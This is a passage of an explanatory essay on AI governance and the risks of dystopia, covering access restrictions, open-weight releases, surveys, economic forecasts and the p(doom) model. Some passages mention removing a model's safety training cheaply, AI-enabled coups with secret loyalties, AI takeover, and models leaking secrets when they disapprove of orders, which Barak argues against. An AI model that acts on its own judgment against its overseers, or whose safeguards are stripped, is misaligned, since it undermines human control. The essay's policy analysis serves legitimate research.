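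But a hospital outside the programme couldn't use the model to check its own custom software. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that restricted access excludes such defenders while attackers find other capable models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds that the two companies can decide who gets the strongest tools and make money from them. Restricting access also gives governments leverage. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that the American order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users, may push other countries towards Chinese AI.

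Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for tighter control in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. The government could not use this power for any other purpose, and the law would guard against political favouritism.

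Amodei argues that transparency rules were enough while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that Claude Mythos Preview has since made the danger to cybersecurity clear. He thinks neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He therefore proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state should have access to AI at least as capable as what the state uses against them.

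Four named risks are fairly narrow, so the two proposals are closer than they appear in the public dispute. They would probably differ when a test was inconclusive. For example, six out of ten novices might complete a dangerous laboratory step with a model's help, and four out of ten without it. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Barak's principle seems to favour releasing the model with close monitoring, whereas Amodei's regulator could hold it back. Releasing the model might help someone build a weapon, while holding it back would leave it with its developer, and perhaps the state, until the doubt was resolved.

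Barak has a good argument for monitoring. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal has little to lose by trying an American model, but one who fears detection may decide not to. Barak is less persuasive when he says that if a model is reliable enough for national security work, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. A model can serve trusted users well and still be easy for hostile ones to misuse. Both men work for companies that such rules would affect.

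*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes restricting access much more. Anyone could use and download models of limited capability for learning. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with stricter identity checks for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them freely. An independent body would assign each model to a tier.

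It is hard to decide where the top tier should start as AI improves. If it starts at a fixed level of capability, nearly every new model will eventually belong in it. If the threshold rises with the most capable models, the public will always have weaker AI than the vetted organisations.

### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models let people avoid these gatekeepers. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a commercial chatbot, the authorities may be able to get her questions from the company, whereas a model on her own computer keeps them private. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the agents activists need, so this protection depends on having better hardware.

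The same independence means that a developer cannot undo its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, with a hosted model that turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but OpenAI cannot recall the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. Removing safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about altered copies.

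One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small additions can accumulate. If each release increased the yearly risk of a major attack by 10 per cent of its previous level, no single release would look decisive, but ten would raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level.

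The Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes open models, accepts much of this. Its staff and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which recommends stricter capability limits for open releases than for closed ones because developers can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. It also notes that the largest models need a lot of computing power, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-funded attackers. Cheaper chips would let attackers with less money use these models too.

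Companies in the debate over open-weight AI models have commercial interests in its outcome. Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Nvidia, whose chief executive campaigns for open models, sells the chips that run them. Yet both companies oppose a blanket ban, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A ban in the United States alone would also not cover most of the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

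Some dangers have a remedy that doesn't require controlling models. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends guarding the physical steps that a biological attack needs, such as ordering synthetic DNA. This works whether the attacker used an open or a closed model, and it centralises less power than controlling models would. It can't stop cyberattacks, though, because they don't need a laboratory. If dangerous materials became easy to make anywhere, guarding them might require a lot of surveillance.

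### One approved system or several?

If a health ministry tested ten systems for identifying urgent patients and allowed hospitals to use only the best, it could audit that one far more thoroughly than all ten, and a single correction would reach every hospital. But a patient whom the system misjudged at one hospital would be misjudged at the next, as happens in any monoculture. Barak mentions a similar advantage of shared systems in cybersecurity, where many different systems could be protected partly by updating an AI layer they all share. An attacker who found a flaw in that layer, though, might get into all of them.

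Open weights don't guarantee variety. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few open models, they inherit the same biases and weaknesses. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but people who downloaded a copy have to install the fix themselves. Closed services are no more varied. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, reports that three providers handle about 88 per cent of American companies' AI traffic.

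The ministry could approve two systems and choose the second partly because it makes different mistakes from the first. If the best system misses 4 per cent of urgent patients, a second that misses 6 per cent could still catch three quarters of the patients the first one misses. Only 1 per cent of urgent patients would then be missed by both. Using both would cause more false alarms, because each would also mark some patients as urgent who could have waited.

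Auditors can also all miss the same problems. Amodei would accept either a single government agency or several licensed private evaluators. If one agency does all the testing, every developer prepares for the same tests, and any flaw they miss may be present in every approved model. Having several evaluators lets companies look for the most lenient one, so the government would have to compare the evaluators' results.

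### How long should the benefits wait?

Delaying AI harms the people it would have helped sooner. If AI-designed medicine would save 5 million lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths. A lasting dystopia could affect eight billion people. If living under it counted as equal to dying, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of dystopia by more than 0.125 percentage points. Counting later generations strengthens the case for waiting. But a delay might not reduce the chance at all, and could increase it by giving a less careful developer the lead.

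Barak thinks the best reason for a pause is that it would give safety research more time. He is less confident that governments would use the time to adapt, because they reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. If the pause covered training new models but not selling existing ones, it could intensify the race for customers. It could also entrench today's leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that already had the bomb. Checking that everyone had stopped might require inspections intrusive enough to concentrate power.

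Competition makes waiting harder. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as a medieval army facing soldiers from the Second World War, so he wants democracies to stay ahead. Karnofsky has seen companies reason the same way, each claiming it must build transformative AI before its rivals do. He suggests giving more trust to those who would give up some of their lead for safety, though he admits it is hard to tell who would use great power well.

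Governments can avoid part of the conflict by regulating AI differently from the products it helps to create. Amodei wants stricter tests for frontier models but faster approval for the medicines they help to discover. Approval now typically takes seven or eight years, and shortening it by a year would help patients without reducing the time for safety research on AI.

### Proposals that serve several aims

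Several proposals try to reduce more than one danger at once. The table gives their likely effects.

| Proposal | Misuse | Concentrated power | AI with the wrong goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models for outside auditors and researchers | Slightly more risk of leaks | Lower | Lower |
| Shared public computing centres | Depends on who may use them | Lower, if the government doesn't choose the users | Somewhat lower, if safety researchers get time on them |
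| Models that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally | Little change | Lower, unless someone removes the refusals | Higher, if models act on their own judgment |
| Publishing all frontier research | Higher, if dangerous methods spread | Lower | Lower |

Giving outsiders access to models has the fewest drawbacks. *Model access for third parties* predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that outside safety researchers and auditors should get the same models as a developer's own staff. One audit could check for both wrong goals and secret loyalties, and *AI-enabled coups* notes that measures against coups and AI takeover overlap a lot. But the company must not be able to choose which outsiders get access, which probably requires a legal right of access.

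In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, one participant cautioned that some protections against coups could make an AI takeover more likely. For example, a government might support several rival developers so that none could dominate, but competition could leave each with less time for safety.

Public computing centres would help universities and small hospitals that can download an open model but can't afford to run it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, set up a group to plan one called CalCompute. Such a centre wouldn't provide access to closed models, and a government that allocated the computing time could favour its friends.

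Training models to refuse costs little and needs no new institutions, but Barak considers it "doomed to fail" as the main defence against a power grab. A model inside a classified network has no access to news or outside contacts, so it may lack the context to identify the purpose of its work. One copy could plan troop transport while another drafted an emergency decree, and neither task would look like a coup. He also doesn't want AI systems to leak secrets whenever they disapprove of an order. That objection applies less to a model that only refuses to help, since refusing takes far less independence than leaking. Barak would rather give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI, because an AI monitor can read any number of documents and its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

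The most ambitious combination is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which also proposes auctioning permits for robots and computing hardware. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan's other principles, listed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, are to publish all frontier research, let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, and make progress reversible by destroying new computing hardware if the deal fails. Publishing the research would make it harder to hide a secret loyalty, but *Total research transparency would be nice* acknowledges that companies would lose their secrets and the United States would lose its lead.

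A critical reply, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and the world has to decide whether to allow it. If the two governments disagreed, the plan would give them no agreed step between arguing and destroying the hardware.

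## How likely are these outcomes, and how good are the reasons for doubt?

Nobody has a reliable probability for dystopia, which makes it harder to judge whether a remedy is worth its side effects. Most surveys cover human extinction, jobs or general worries about AI. A few cover extreme inequality or authoritarian rule, but not whether these would last or whether people could still change them.

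### What surveys have found

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About half of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 73 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and 71 per cent did so for AI worsening economic inequality. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these figures aren't probabilities.

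Researchers in the same survey estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the exact question. The quoted wording combines extinction with one kind of dystopia, so the answers don't show how likely they thought either was.

How a question is asked can also change the answers enormously. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

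O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise such surveys for hiding how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 5 per cent of the people they invited completed the survey. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. Bias got 4.5 per cent, alignment and control 4.0, concentrated power 3.9, inequality 3.8 and existential risk 3.4. The three routes to dystopia were therefore the main worry of similar numbers of people. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think a dystopia quite likely.

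The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to forecasting dystopia. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Without assuming rapid progress, experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two. Even this question doesn't measure lock-in, because a country that becomes authoritarian can become democratic again.

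People who work on security seem more worried about losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals, nearly all of whom had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. According to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Such a loss of control could mean extinction, dystopia or something less serious.

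The public is less hopeful about AI than the experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of experts and 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### What economists expect

The most detailed forecasts are about the American economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts.

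| United States | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Karger and colleagues calculate that annual output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion with rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. If wealth grows in line with output, the poorer 90 per cent of households would own 20 per cent of the larger total instead of 25 per cent of the smaller one. These amounts are almost equal, so the richest tenth would receive nearly all the extra wealth. However, the calculation combines answers to separate questions, and superforecasters expected the richest tenth to own only 75 per cent of wealth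 even with rapid progress.

This would be a very unequal country but not a dystopia, since the typical household would be better off than today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that the richest tenth last owned 80 per cent of American wealth in 1939. By 1985 their share was below 63 per cent, so concentration on that scale was reversible when the economy still needed workers.

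A labour share of 45 per cent is far above the near-zero share in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and closer to the middle scenario that Albrecht prefers. The economists expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, and shortages of energy and chips to limit growth. But they were much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their combined forecasts implied about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

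Experts also expect poor countries to keep growing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that rapid AI progress would lead to growth of 5 per cent in advanced economies in 2050 and close to 6 per cent in developing ones. The recent rates are about 2 and 4.4 per cent, so developing countries' lead in growth would shrink from 2.4 percentage points to about one. Because developing countries' populations are growing faster, their income per person might hardly catch up.

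### A model of the possible futures

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try to organise the possibilities. People in AI use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually extinction. The model has four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
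- p₄: if its goals are good at first, it cannot be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong.

If transformative AI doesn't arrive, life continues much as before. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth is faster but not explosive. If it takes over with good goals and stays correctable, the result is enormous wealth, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia. The other two paths lead to doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment:

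p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The paper doesn't estimate these probabilities. If all four are 30 per cent, p(doom) is about 5 per cent, and if all four are 60 per cent, it is about 30 per cent.

The formula covers only some dystopias. It leaves out deliberate misuse, so a dictatorship with perfectly obedient AI would count as safe because the AI had not taken over. A society in which biased systems had created a hereditary caste would also count as safe. Growiec and Prettner do recognise that many people could live badly even under an AI with broadly good goals. For example, an AI that maximised average consumption would do so regardless of who received it.

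The second part of the model asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends on how much satisfaction people get from extra consumption:

satisfaction = (C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and θ measures aversion to risk. Death counts as zero satisfaction. When θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, so satisfaction stays below 1 however rich people get. As θ approaches 1, the formula approaches the natural logarithm of C, which has no upper limit.

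Growiec and Prettner model a case in which AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. They find that society should accept up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction if θ is 1, but only about a one in 100,000 chance if θ is 2, the value they consider more realistic.

Their results also depend on how well off people are at the start. The figures imply that people begin with about 47,000 times the survival minimum. When θ is 2, they already have 99.998 per cent of the greatest possible satisfaction, so growth can add almost nothing to it. The table shows the results if they start with 50 times the minimum instead.

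| Starting consumption | Acceptable risk if θ is 1 | Acceptable risk if θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times the survival minimum | 45% | 0.001% |
| 50 times the survival minimum | 68% | 1% |

The figure of one in 100,000 therefore comes mostly from the starting value. The case for spending more on safety depends less on that value. With θ at 1, removing a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 per cent of all consumption every year in the paper's version, and about 75 per cent with the lower starting value. None of these calculations includes a value for life in a dystopia, which many people would prefer to death.

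### Is AI a normal technology?

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, now the best-known case against expecting sudden change. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they think AI is important and compare it to electricity, cars and the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to do so.

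They divide the process into three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between the first two stages, because a model's test scores don't show whether a product based on it is useful.

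AI capabilities have improved faster than experts expected. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* estimated up to 27 hours for the best public models, but at 50 per cent success. In Karger and colleagues' "slow" scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person one day. AI may already have passed that point, although METR's tasks are easier to check than most freelance work.

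The spread of AI has been less even. More than a billion people use chatbots, but in the second quarter of 2026 fewer than one in five people of working age worldwide used generative AI, and there is still little sign of an effect on total employment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to come after invention, so fast invention doesn't refute them. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will exist.

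Critics reply that AI can speed up its own diffusion. Factories had to replace their machinery and rearrange their floors to benefit from electric motors, whereas an AI agent can often use the software a company's employees already have. This is plausible for office work, but a hospital still has to decide who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence against its argument.

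Slow diffusion would make full automation much less likely in the near future and give governments time to spread ownership. It would offer less protection against the other dangers. The Dutch tax authority ruined families with software far simpler than a language model, and the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users in one evening. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as mass surveillance and democratic decline become far more important than the catastrophes that usually get attention.

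### Do these scenarios leave out politics?

In his Noema essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan raises another objection, that predictions about AI treat the course of technology as inevitable. History gives this objection some support. Industrialisation brought harsh working conditions, but also unions and socialist parties that fought them, and Jedlička expects similar resistance to AI.

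The objection is strongest against forecasts that calculate a final distribution of income without considering how voters would react. It is weaker against conditional predictions. For example, Trammell and Patel describe what would happen without redistribution, and Growiec and Prettner say that the chance of AI having the wrong goals depends greatly on what people do now.

Politics can also make the outcome worse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 75 per cent of respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. One of their main fears was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to regulate them. Even popular measures may not become law. In Karger and colleagues' study, 71.8 per cent of the economists supported retraining for workers at risk from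 automation, but they saw only a 10 per cent chance of it being introduced by the end of 2026.

### Do they distract from present harms?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the future draws attention and research away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. O'Donovan and colleagues agree that policymakers should concentrate on problems that already concern the public.

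Their data give some reason to doubt that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about others. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent against 2 per cent). This is only a correlation among researchers, and it doesn't show how governments divide their money.

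The complaint is also weaker against work on dystopia than against work on extinction, because several routes to dystopia begin with harms that already exist. An investigator who finds out why a welfare system wrongly accuses migrants helps those migrants now and makes a lasting underclass less likely. But a regulator with ten inspectors still has to choose between checking that system and testing the newest frontier model.

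### How improbable is a long chain of steps?

Readers who find every step of a story likely may not notice that the story as a whole can still be unlikely. For example, shared hiring software would produce a caste society only after five steps, from many employers using the same few systems to children inheriting the disadvantage. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent.

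People often estimate each step separately, though, and the steps may share a cause. Suppose regulators are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each step has a 95 per cent chance if they are weak and a 45 per cent chance if they are strong. Each step still has a 70 per cent chance on average, but the chance of all five is now about 40 per cent. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall chance. If the first four steps caused so much anger that the last had only a 30 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be about 7 per cent.

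There may also be several routes to dystopia. If three independent routes each had a 17 per cent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one would do so is about 42 per cent. The real routes aren't independent, because a strong democracy would make all of them less likely.

A good future can also depend on many things going right. Suppose a society relies on five safeguards, such as elections, courts and a free press, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of surviving the century. If losing any one caused a dystopia, the risk would be 83 per cent. If it took the loss of all five, the risk would be about 0.24 per cent. The risk therefore depends much more on how well the safeguards can replace one another than on each one's exact chance of surviving.
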